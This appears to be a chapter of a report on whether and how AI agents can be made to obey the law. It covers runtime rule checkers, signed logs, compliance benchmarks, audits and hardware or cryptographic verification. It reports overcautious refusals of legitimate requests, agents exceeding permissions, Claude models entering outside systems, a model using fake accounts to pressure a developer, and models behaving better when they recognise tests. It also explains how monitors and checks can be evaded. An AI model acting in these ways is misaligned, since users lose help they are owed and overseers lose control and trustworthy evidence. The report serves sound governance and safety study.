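*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed recent example. It is designed for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that companies write for agents. A skill often includes rules in ordinary language, such as asking the user before deleting anything, but usually nothing forces the agent to follow them.

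When the agent proposes a tool call, VIGIL pauses it and converts the record of the run so far into a list of events, each with an action, its details and its outcome. A language model then drafts a translation of the rule from everyday language into VIGIL's policy language, fitting it to those events, and ordinary software rejects any part of the draft that doesn't match them. VIGIL tests whether the call is consistent with the rule using a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If the call isn't consistent with the rule, VIGIL blocks it and identifies the step at fault. The deployer can then stop the agent, ask a person or let the agent try another plan.

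VIGIL's policy language can express a flat prohibition, a precondition (the agent may do X only after Y) or a duty to follow up (after X, the agent must do Y). VIGIL can block a breach of the first two before it happens. It can identify a breach of the third only when the run ends, because until then the agent might still comply. A rule that the agent must tell customers after changing a price is therefore harder to enforce in advance than a rule that it must get approval before the change.

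Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. It caught 69 of the 72 and raised false alarms on eight of the 80 clean runs. AgentSpec, an older system that judges each action as the agent proposes it, caught 34. A language model that read the whole record caught 48, with five false alarms. The difference comes mostly from rules about sequence. In one run with a skill from the software company Databricks, for example, the agent had to stop if a tool was missing or out of date. Each of its commands looked harmless by itself, but it carried on after a version check didn't give the required result.

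The test probably overstates how well VIGIL would work in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues left out ambiguous cases and nearly half of the remaining runs broke a rule. If only one run in a hundred broke a rule in ordinary use, the same error rates would produce about 96 correct alarms and 990 false ones per 10,000 runs, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. Staff who deal with that many false alarms will soon start approving everything.

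Speed is less of a problem. The solver took 0.27 seconds on average. Translation took about four seconds, but a deployer could translate each rule once and reuse the result.

VIGIL missed a violation in which an agent ran a script that created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, because it detected only that the agent had run a script. One of the false alarms came from the translation, which dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar. As a result, VIGIL flagged a violation when the agent moved a single appointment.

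### A payment rule, worked through

Suppose a company's AI agent pays invoices, and the rule is that it may not pay a party under sanctions without human approval. In the notation of the German distance rule, this is

**G**(payment(x) ∧ match(x) → **O** approval(x))

where x is the complete payment order, including the payee, the bank account and the amount. The term match(x) is true if the payee may be on a sanctions list. **O** without a time limit means "at some earlier moment".

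At 10:00 the agent proposes to pay €48,000 to a shipping company. The check pauses the payment because the company's name is similar to one on the list and nobody has approved the order, which it sends to a compliance officer. She compares registration numbers, sees that the company is not the one on the list, and approves the payment at 10:20. At 10:25 the agent submits the order again, but with a different account number taken from a new email. Her approval doesn't cover the changed order, so the check stops the payment. If the rule had tied approval only to the payee's name, the money would have gone to whoever sent the email.

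In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose a standard for this kind of approval. Each permission covers one exact action, expires, and works only once. Missing, outdated or conflicting evidence doesn't count as approval. In a small test system for payments, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission. Exactly one payment went through in each of 100 runs.

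The check is only as good as its inputs.

| Input | Where it comes from | What the check can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment order | The agent's tool call | Payments that take another route |
| Sanctions list | The government's published list | Unlisted companies that a sanctioned person owns |
| Possible match | Software that compares names | Names that the software fails to connect |
| Approval | The compliance officer | Whether she really examined the evidence |

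American sanctions generally cover companies in which sanctioned people together own at least half, even if the company is on no list. To comply with the law, a check against sanctions lists would therefore need ownership records too. The check would not establish whether the invoice is genuine or who will eventually receive the money.

The rule itself is also flawed, because a manager's approval doesn't make it legal to pay a sanctioned party. Such a payment normally requires a government licence. A better specification would require the officer to record either why the match is false or the licence number.

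### Signed mandates and logs

An approval has little value in a dispute if nobody can prove who gave it. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes that the principal sign a digital mandate, modelled on the contract in Italian civil law by which one person acts for another. The mandate identifies the principal and the agent, lists the tools the agent may use, limits their use, for example by capping the total payment, and sets an expiry date. For each tool, the principal decides whether the agent may act alone, must ask a person or may not use it. An agent that passes work to another agent can't give that agent wider powers than its own.

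Software between the agent and its tools compares every call with the mandate, then permits it, refuses it or sends it to a person. It refuses anything the mandate doesn't cover, and it decides without using a language model. This method suits rules about authority, such as who may spend money or open a confidential file.

The software also records each decision in a log that is hard to alter unnoticed. Each entry r_i gets a fingerprint

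h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

where H is a function that turns any data into a short code, h_{i−1} is the previous entry's fingerprint and ‖ means that the two are joined together. If someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An outside body regularly timestamps the latest fingerprints, so the operator can't quietly recalculate them all. The operator could still suppress entries made since the last timestamp.

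Mandato is a design, and Racioppi has published a plan for testing it but no results. Even a perfect version would limit only what the agent has authority to do. An agent with a mandate to spend €10,000 a month on advertising could spend all of it on misleading advertisements without exceeding its authority.

### Open-weight models

Users of an open-weight model can leave out the filters and runtime checks, and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer of a closed model can repair a safeguard for every user or cut off a customer, but as Constantin points out, nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The model's built-in safeguards may also be weak to begin with. TechInformed reports that when government agencies tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

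Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining, a property called tamper resistance. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to resist simulated attempts to retrain it. In their tests, the safeguards withstood thousands of steps of retraining. Later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the retraining could defeat this kind of protection, and warned that its strength is easy to overestimate.

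Removing dangerous material from the training data has lasted better. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 400 times as many parameters, and Moonshot's figures show how much hacking ability it still had before anyone tried to retrain it.

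Tamper resistance of this kind also does little to enforce most laws, because an agent needs only ordinary skills to deceive a customer or ignore a court order. For open-weight agents, a more promising approach is to have someone other than the person running the agent do the checking. For example, a bank can apply the sanctions rule to every payment order it receives, whichever model produced it and however the customer has modified that model. This works only when the agent needs something that another party controls, so it would not stop someone from generating illegal images on a home computer.

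## How well do current systems obey legal rules?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI systems usually refused openly illegal requests but often broke the law while doing ordinary work. The best model in a military planning test from early 2026 respected 92% of the legal limits, but agents choosing a picture for a website picked one they had no licence to use about four times in ten. Developers have released stronger models since then, so these figures are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes AI systems make than of how often the latest ones make them.

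Obeying the law takes at least four abilities, and most tests don't measure them separately. Suppose a hospital has an AI agent that handles patient records. The agent has to know that the law gives health data special protection. When a doctor asks it to email a spreadsheet, it has to notice that the file contains health data, even if the doctor doesn't say so. If a manager tells it to sell the records to an insurer, it has to refuse. And when it gets a legal job, such as finding patients for a drug trial, it has to do that job without searching files it has no right to open, and an agent that would never sell the records might still fail at this.

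### Noticing legal limits in war

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model acted as a commander and wrote a plan. Three AI models then marked the plans using checklists written by experts in military law. The checklists covered the legal limits that arise when, for example, a protected site is beside the target or an enemy uses human shields.

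| Model | Legal limits respected | Legal limits mentioned | Scenarios refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 89% | 84% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 83% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79% | 75% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76% | 70% | 5% |
| Three small models | 31% to 39% | 25% to 30% | 1% to 2% |

The small models matter because they can run on a laptop in the field without a link to a data centre. They often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects hospitals. Compressing them to save memory made this worse, and the weakest, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 31% to 7.5%. The leading models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging whether the expected harm to civilians was proportionate.

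The share of limits that a model mentions mainly measures whether it notices them, though a model also can't mention a rule it doesn't know. Li and colleagues conclude that models break the law mostly because they overlook the limits, since the models that mentioned more limits also respected more. That correlation is weak evidence, because a more capable model tends to do better at both. A more direct test had five of the models reason before answering. They wrote out checks, such as whether the target was a protected site, and their compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

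In another experiment, the models received conflicting intelligence reports and tended to pick one and ignore the contradiction. Li and colleagues scored this as poor tactics, but it is also a legal problem, because the duty to take precautions includes checking what the target is.

The main weakness of the test is the marking. The three judges were themselves among the models tested, and they marked every model's plans, including their own. In a check on 27 scenarios, each judge disagreed with human experts between 7% and 15% of the time. A majority vote should remove some of these errors, but neighbouring large models are only about three points apart, so their exact ranking means little. The gap between the large and small models is far too wide for marking errors to explain.

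### Staying lawful on an ordinary job

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents break the law when nobody asks them to. The researchers wrote 60 harmless workplace requests that an agent could carry out legally or illegally, then expanded them to 600 variations. The requests covered data protection, copyright, competition, consumer protection, discrimination and scientific misconduct. For example, a user might ask an agent to email a special offer to a company's customers, some of whom have refused marketing. The agents acted through software tools, and an automatic check compared each action with a list based on EU legislation.

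Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the seven models, acted legally in 55% of runs, and Qwen3 14B, the worst, did so in 38%. Newer models have replaced all seven, so these rates don't measure how often current models act legally.

The finding that larger models didn't do better may last longer, but it is less certain than it sounds. Three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters acted legally 53%, 38% and 45% of the time. However, these are only three models from one family, and each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. In the military test, models with three or four billion parameters did far worse than much larger ones. Size probably helps a model recognise a hospital in a description of a battlefield, but it may not make an agent more likely to check who has refused marketing.

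Lichkovski and colleagues also put the relevant EU articles into Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions and told it to comply. This made almost no difference, which suggests that a lack of legal knowledge was not the main problem. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of legal knowledge. Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark that would measure how well a system understands what compliance requires and detect whether it stops complying when the context changes.

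The scoring by Lichkovski and colleagues has a serious flaw. They discarded every run in which the agent didn't use the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of runs in the worst category. An agent that noticed a legal problem and asked the user about it, which is often the right thing to do, would have got no credit. They also scored only the agent's first response. Later benchmarks cover longer work. They include *CXBench* (2026), on customer service in regulated industries, and *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), on agents that work persistently in realistic workplaces.

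### Looking for the copyright notice

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), which found that agents put their tasks ahead of copyright law, shows more clearly where agents go wrong. The study tested 11 models released between May 2024 and December 2025. Each agent had to choose a picture for a website, a piece of merchandise or an investor presentation. Of the 200 available photographs, half came from the US National Park Service and were free to use, and half were copyrighted stock photos. The two halves looked equally good, so an agent could reliably tell them apart only by opening the copyright notice stored with each file.

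The agents and a group of human volunteers worked under four instructions. The table shows how often they chose a copyrighted picture, averaged over the three tasks.

| | No mention of copyright | Told to respect copyright | Told to hurry | Told to hurry and not worry about licences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
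| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

Random choice would pick a copyrighted picture half the time. Without a reminder, Llama 4 Scout did no better than chance, and the best models did only a little better.

Hui and colleagues read 100 of the violations to find out why they happened. In about 45, the agent never opened a copyright notice. In about 25, it read the notice and used the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed the user already had a licence and sometimes because it had mixed up the pictures. The agent knowingly put the user's wishes ahead of the law in only about ten. The rest were other errors, such as citing a file that didn't exist.

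Most of these agents therefore failed to notice the licence issue, and a short reminder helped a lot. The closed models even did better when the user told them not to worry about licences, perhaps because the word "licences" served as a reminder. The open-weight models did worse under this instruction, and so did people.

The reminder worked here, whereas the full legal text did little in the EU test. This may be because "respect copyright" points the agent to a specific check it can make with one tool, while several pages of legislation leave the agent to work out what to check. The two tests also used different models and tasks, which could also explain the difference.

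The comparison with people is rough, because Hui and colleagues had only about 15 volunteers for each of the twelve combinations of task and instruction, 176 in total. The test may also be too strict. A junior designer who finds a stock photo in a project folder could reasonably assume that the company has paid for it, but the test counted this assumption as a violation when an agent made it. The rates therefore probably overstate how often such agents would infringe copyright in a real office.

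By the end of 2025, more capable models did only slightly better. When copyright was not mentioned, GPT-4o (May 2024) chose a copyrighted picture 44% of the time, and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) did so 40% of the time.

### Many decisions in a row

An agent that usually obeys the law can still break it at some point in a long task. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war among six fictional countries, with one model playing all six. In each of 14 turns, every country chose actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to bombing. Five of the options were attacks on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Five others were attacks on places such as railway stations and power plants, which can have both civilian and military uses and may or may not be lawful targets.

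Gemini 2.5 attacked a civilian target in 17% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 67%. Each simulation involved up to 252 choices, so even Llama 3.1's average of 3.5 civilian strikes is little more than 1% of its decisions. A test of a single decision would usually have missed these strikes.

The strikes were also concentrated in certain simulations. For each model, simulations with any civilian strikes averaged about five. Estimated civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. It isn't clear whether the models became less restrained or the war became more severe. Since six copies of the same model were reacting to one another, one attack on a city could have provoked others.

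The experiment tests whether a model stays lawful while pursuing a goal. It tests much less whether the model notices legal problems, because the list of options explicitly named the hospital and the refugee camp. The list is also the experiment's main weakness. Half of the options were military strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and few real commanders are given a list that includes bombing a refugee camp. The experiment also didn't compare the models with humans. All three models are old, so the lasting lesson is that testers need to follow an agent through a long task.

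### Refusing illegal orders

Refusing an unlawful order is the easiest of the four abilities to test, and AI systems have done best at it. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight leading models of the time with 322 requests that openly violated humanitarian law. The requests were based on the 161 customary rules listed by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Most of the models refused most of the requests, although requests that used technical language or asked for computer code exposed weaknesses. Adding a standard safety instruction made most models explain their refusals better.

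Every request was explicitly unlawful, so a model that refused to discuss war at all would have had a perfect refusal rate. Someone who wants an illegal attack could also describe the target as a large building with many vehicles outside and leave out that it is a hospital. Drinkall similarly argues that refusing explicit violations is useful but may not be enough in real conflicts.

Across the nine models in the military planning test, those that refused more often also tended to comply more with legal limits, largely because the small models rarely did either. But GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 and respected slightly fewer legal limits in its plans. Li and colleagues conclude that how often a model refuses is "completely decoupled" from how lawfully it acts, but their figures don't support such a strong claim.

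The pattern of refusals is a stronger reason to distrust them. The closed models all refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union. Li and colleagues considered the violence in the two groups equally severe. The models seem to have reacted to a politically sensitive subject rather than to the legality of what they were asked to do.

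### Refusing too much

AI systems can err by helping people break good laws or by refusing legitimate requests. *Blind Refusal* measures the second error, using 1,290 invented requests for help in getting round a rule. In most of them, the rule was plainly unjust or absurd, came from someone with no authority to make it, was unfairly applied or deserved an exception. The others involved fair rules, for comparison. The researchers tested 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1.

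The models gave usable help in only 25% of the cases where the rule didn't deserve to be obeyed, compared with 4% where it did. Some of these requests required knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system, but the models still refused 60% of the time when those requests were excluded.

In 57.5% of the cases with a bad rule, an AI grader judged that the model had considered whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, but in many of those cases the model still refused to help. The true share is probably lower, because human reviewers found that the grader gave the models too much credit for considering this. The reviewers agreed closely with the grader about whether a model had helped.

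Making a model more willing to help doesn't solve this. Grok 4 helped in 58% of the cases with bad rules, more than any other model, but also in 34% of the cases with fair ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped in about 8% to 11% of the cases with bad rules. Gemini and Claude were the best at telling the two kinds of rule apart, though no model did it well. A tester therefore needs both requests that a model should help with and requests that it should refuse, as in China's standard for chatbots.

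The figures are weaker evidence about obedience to law than they first appear. Many of the rules came from landlords, employers, schools or clubs rather than governments. The researchers also counted a response as a refusal if it suggested a lawful alternative, such as making a formal complaint, but didn't help the user break the rule. If the rule is a valid but unjust statute, some supporters of law-following AI would call that response correct.

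Other refusals are mistakes on almost any view. *Blind Refusal* gives the example of a tenant who wants to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families. Such a policy is usually illegal in the United States, so a model that refuses to help the tenant protects a landlord who is breaking the law.

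## How can compliance be checked?

The benchmark results so far show how often particular models broke particular rules while researchers were observing them. A regulator or a rival state needs to know whether a system obeys the rule in everyday use. This requires evidence that a given system obeys the rule and that it is the system actually running. Test results alone are not enough because the operator could swap the model the next day, even after thousands of clean tests. Proof that the approved model is running is also not enough, since that model may itself break the law.

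### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a bank's AI agent passes 3,000 independent tests of a rule without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If a system breaks a rule in one of every thousand cases, the chance that 3,000 independent tests find no violations is about 5%. A tester who sees no violations in 3,000 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a violation support a rate below 3/n at the same confidence level.

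Even a violation rate of one in a thousand allows up to 1,000 violations a day if the agent takes a million actions a day. To support a claim of fewer than one violation a day, the tester would need about three million tests without a violation, and a single violation would raise that to about 4.7 million tests. Computers can run that many tests, but someone has to mark them. At five minutes each, three million legal judgements would take one lawyer about 125 years of full-time work. Another model could mark them much faster, but if it can't recognise a certain kind of violation, extra tests won't reveal that kind.

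The tests also have to be independent. A tester might write 100 scenarios and reword each one 30 times. If the agent treats all the rewordings alike, the tester effectively has 100 tests, which support only the claim that the violation rate is below 3%, or up to 30,000 violations a day.

Even independent tests are evidence only about cases like those tested. If the bank draws its test cases from last year's transactions, the results may not hold for the new kinds of requests that fraudsters devise this year.

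### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better in the test than in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested. If they did detect it, their results deserve less trust, but the good behaviour might look the same either way.

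If the bank's agent recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 of the 3,000 clean results are informative, and they support a rate below 1% instead of below 0.1%. The tester doesn't know what share of tests the agent recognises. If it recognises every test, the results are no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

A test could also make a system look worse than it is, because a model that treats its environment as a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

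Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by copying real jobs, including their dull parts and spelling mistakes. They can also examine the model's internal signals. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This suggests that recognising tests had inflated the model's scores, but the method works only if researchers have found the right signals.

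### From evidence to a claim

Since no set of tests can establish compliance alone, engineers in fields such as aviation combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance case. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides such a case into claims about what must be true, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. For the bank, the claim might be that the agent doesn't pay sanctioned companies, and the evidence would be 3,000 tests in which it made no such payment. The argument would have to explain why next month's payments will resemble those tests.

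Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak point for AI agents. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices from the perspective of military command and control, the work of directing forces in the field. The established practices relied on eight assumptions, and AI agents weaken all of them. This matters in practice because in June 2026 the Pentagon, promising "rigorous testing", launched Agent Network, whose agents will scan intelligence and present options to commanders.

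Testers tend to make assumptions that may not hold for AI agents. An agent chooses its own sources and tools during the job, so part of its input doesn't exist until it is running, and a tester may not be able to describe the range of possible inputs well enough to take a fair sample. An agent with a memory may behave differently after a week in a headquarters, so evidence from testing can go out of date even if nobody has changed the system. Parts that work separately may also fail to work together, since two agents can each produce a valid plan and the plans can still conflict.

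Richard and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support broad claims about a whole system's behaviour, such as "this agent complies with humanitarian law", though it could support narrower ones if the methods mature. A better claim would be that, within a specified area and for a specified mission, separate software stops the agent from sending a location on the no-strike list to a weapon. Testers can attack that software directly. The claim should also expire under a stated condition, such as the addition of a new tool or a month of accumulated memory, and a named person should have to renew it. An army would then have to keep renewing approvals, which may be tedious even in peacetime and may not be possible during a war.

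A narrow claim is also easier to satisfy without achieving the law's purpose. A system that blocks strikes on listed places could still hit a school that opened last week if the no-strike list omits it. The law requires the commander to take feasible precautions, and blocking strikes on listed places is only one of them.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

Developers have begun to write assurance cases for their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case on misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend) as eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. The report also lists ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.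 An outsider can therefore challenge a particular claim instead of arguing about whether the company seems responsible.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

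That conclusion is useful but an awkward basis for a law. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, a more capable successor may not be safe, whereas good training or safeguards might carry over. The conclusion also covers only catastrophic risk, and a model that poses none could still regularly break consumer law.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The internal version did include examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

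Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore had to take more on trust, even though the reviewers knew more than before.

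In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had argued in September that this kind of arrangement can't work, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

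The complaint about authority seems the strongest, and legislation could address it. A statute could give auditors a right to documents, as banking law does for supervisors, and Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. Independence is harder to legislate while so few people understand these systems and most of them know one another. METR, at least, doesn't seem to be a lenient reviewer, since it had already found in May that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

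### Attestation by secure hardware

Even an excellent audit covers only the system that the auditor saw. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to their parameters. The most mature of the methods they discussed is attestation, a signed statement by hardware about what it is running. It works like this:

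1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
2. When the machine starts, a protected part of the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. The software can in turn fingerprint the model's parameters.
3. The inspector sends a random number. The hardware signs it together with the fingerprint, so the operator can't reuse an old answer.
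4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the system that passed the tests.

The inspector learns the fingerprint and some details of the hardware, but not the parameters or what users typed. If the developer changes a single parameter, the fingerprint changes. But if the fingerprint leaves out the agent's standing instructions, the operator can instruct the approved model to ignore the law and still pass the check.

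Attestation is already in commercial use. Nvidia has offered it on data-centre chips since the H100, and in a 2024 benchmark, the chips' protected mode slowed typical language model queries by less than 7%. Apple uses attestation so that iPhones send AI requests only to servers running software that outsiders can inspect.

The weakness is physical access. In October 2025 academic researchers attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted signing keys from recent Intel hardware. An operator with such a key can forge the statement. Chip makers generally treat attacks like this as outside what their products protect against. That exclusion is reasonable if a customer is worried about a dishonest employee at a cloud company, but much less reassuring when the suspect is the operator, who has physical access to the servers.

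### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in the chip with mathematics. Suppose a developer wants to prove that an answer y came from a model with secret parameters W. It first publishes a commitment

c = Commit(W, r)

where r is a secret random number. The commitment works like a sealed envelope, since it hides W but the developer can't later claim that it contained a different model. A user sends a prompt x and receives y. The developer then produces a proof that it knows some W and r for which

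c = Commit(W, r) and y = f(W, x)

where f is the calculation the model performs. Software turns this calculation into a huge set of equations, and the proof lets the user check that all of them hold without seeing W. Anyone can check the proof with c, x and y. A developer who used a different model would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents a working system of this kind, FlashProve. One motive is commercial, because a company that routes requests between models might quietly substitute a cheaper one. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, addresses the same concern. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules that slow AI development.

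Proofs of inference are hard to use because they require so much computation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times. This is still an improvement on 2024, when a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took about 15 minutes, according to dcolley (2026), in *Verifiable AI Inference*. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, consider the overhead of existing systems prohibitive and propose lighter proofs.

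An inspector could also ask for proofs of only some answers. If a provider substitutes another model for 1% of its answers, proofs of 300 randomly chosen answers have a 95% chance of exposing it. Proving one answer in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 10% to the provider's computing bill. The provider must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the inspector has picked. Otherwise, it could behave honestly only for those.

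If the inspector may hold a copy of the model, another method takes much less computation. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations, and the inspector reruns the prompt on its own copy and checks the result against the fingerprint. This suits open-weight models, but a government is unlikely to give a rival a copy of a secret military model.

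These proofs show that an answer came from the committed model, not that the model obeys the law, so they are useful only if somebody has tested that same model. They also can't rule out that the operator is running a second model elsewhere.

### Logs that are hard to alter

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs show what software ran, but many legal disputes are about what an agent did. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) points out that software can pass an attestation check and still take a series of unauthorised actions. It proposes a signed log whose entries are linked by fingerprints, as in the Mandato design.

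They divide the work between four components. A planner, usually a language model, proposes an action. A gateway checks it against the agent's permissions and signs a decision to allow or refuse it. A third component, the only one with the necessary passwords, carries out the permitted action, and a recorder adds each event to the log. Software can later check that every recorded action had permission and that no recorded effect followed a refusal. If the log also contains the data the agent received, such as the text of a web page, an auditor can replay the whole job.

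An operator can give an outsider the latest fingerprint without revealing anything else in the log. If the operator arranges the fingerprints in a tree, it can later prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million entries by revealing that entry and about 20 fingerprints. A court could see one disputed payment without seeing other customers' payments.

This adds little delay or overhead. In a small prototype, Rhodes and Kang, who work for AlphaBitCore, measured a delay of 2.7 milliseconds on a simple job and an overhead of 4.4% on batches of simultaneous jobs. Web browsers have also used public logs of this kind for years to catch forged website certificates. But a log can prove only that nobody has changed the entries it contains. If an agent gets a second password and bypasses the gateway, there will be no entry to check.

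Someone also has to search the log competently. Anthropic first looked for break-ins in about 141,000 records of its tests and found three. In August, while collecting records for METR, it found a fourth in a group of records that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other incident as serious. The search was thorough, but a rival state would be unlikely to accept it because Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models.

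### Checks between rival states

A company that refuses to show its logs can be taken to court, but a state usually can't, and the state may have good reasons to refuse. Records that would show a rival that the state's military agents follow a treaty could also reveal which bases the state is watching and how it plans its operations. *Treaty-Following AI* lists this conflict between transparency and security among the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI.

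*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks. One relies on security features in the chips, two rely on separate monitoring devices that inspectors attach to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Six independent layers that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have a more than 98% chance, but these layers are not independent, because one secret data centre would defeat all those that depend on monitored chips.

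States would also have to decide what to verify. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two options. Under inference-only verification, the parties show that their monitored chips run only permitted, finished models, which would suit a pause on training. Under training verification, they show that any training stays within agreed limits, which is probably harder but lets some development continue. Lui warns against relying entirely on inference-only verification. For a rule about how agents behave, verifying inference matters most, since a state could train an acceptable model and then run a different one.

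Sensors outside the chip reveal less than logs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a coil around the power supply of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. He fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work, which consisted of idling and answering prompts. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was secretly training, including when he disguised the training in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds.

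The result is impressive for a device that needs no access to the software, but the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine signals from many chips. Kimpson's method relies on a truthful recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and fail to detect it later, so inspectors would need to supervise the recording. The method also can't tell a lawful answer from an unlawful one.

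Another option is to audit how companies use all their computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide it between research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check these reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company log every hour its chips work. They think the basic version wouldn't work against a company with a strong reason to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

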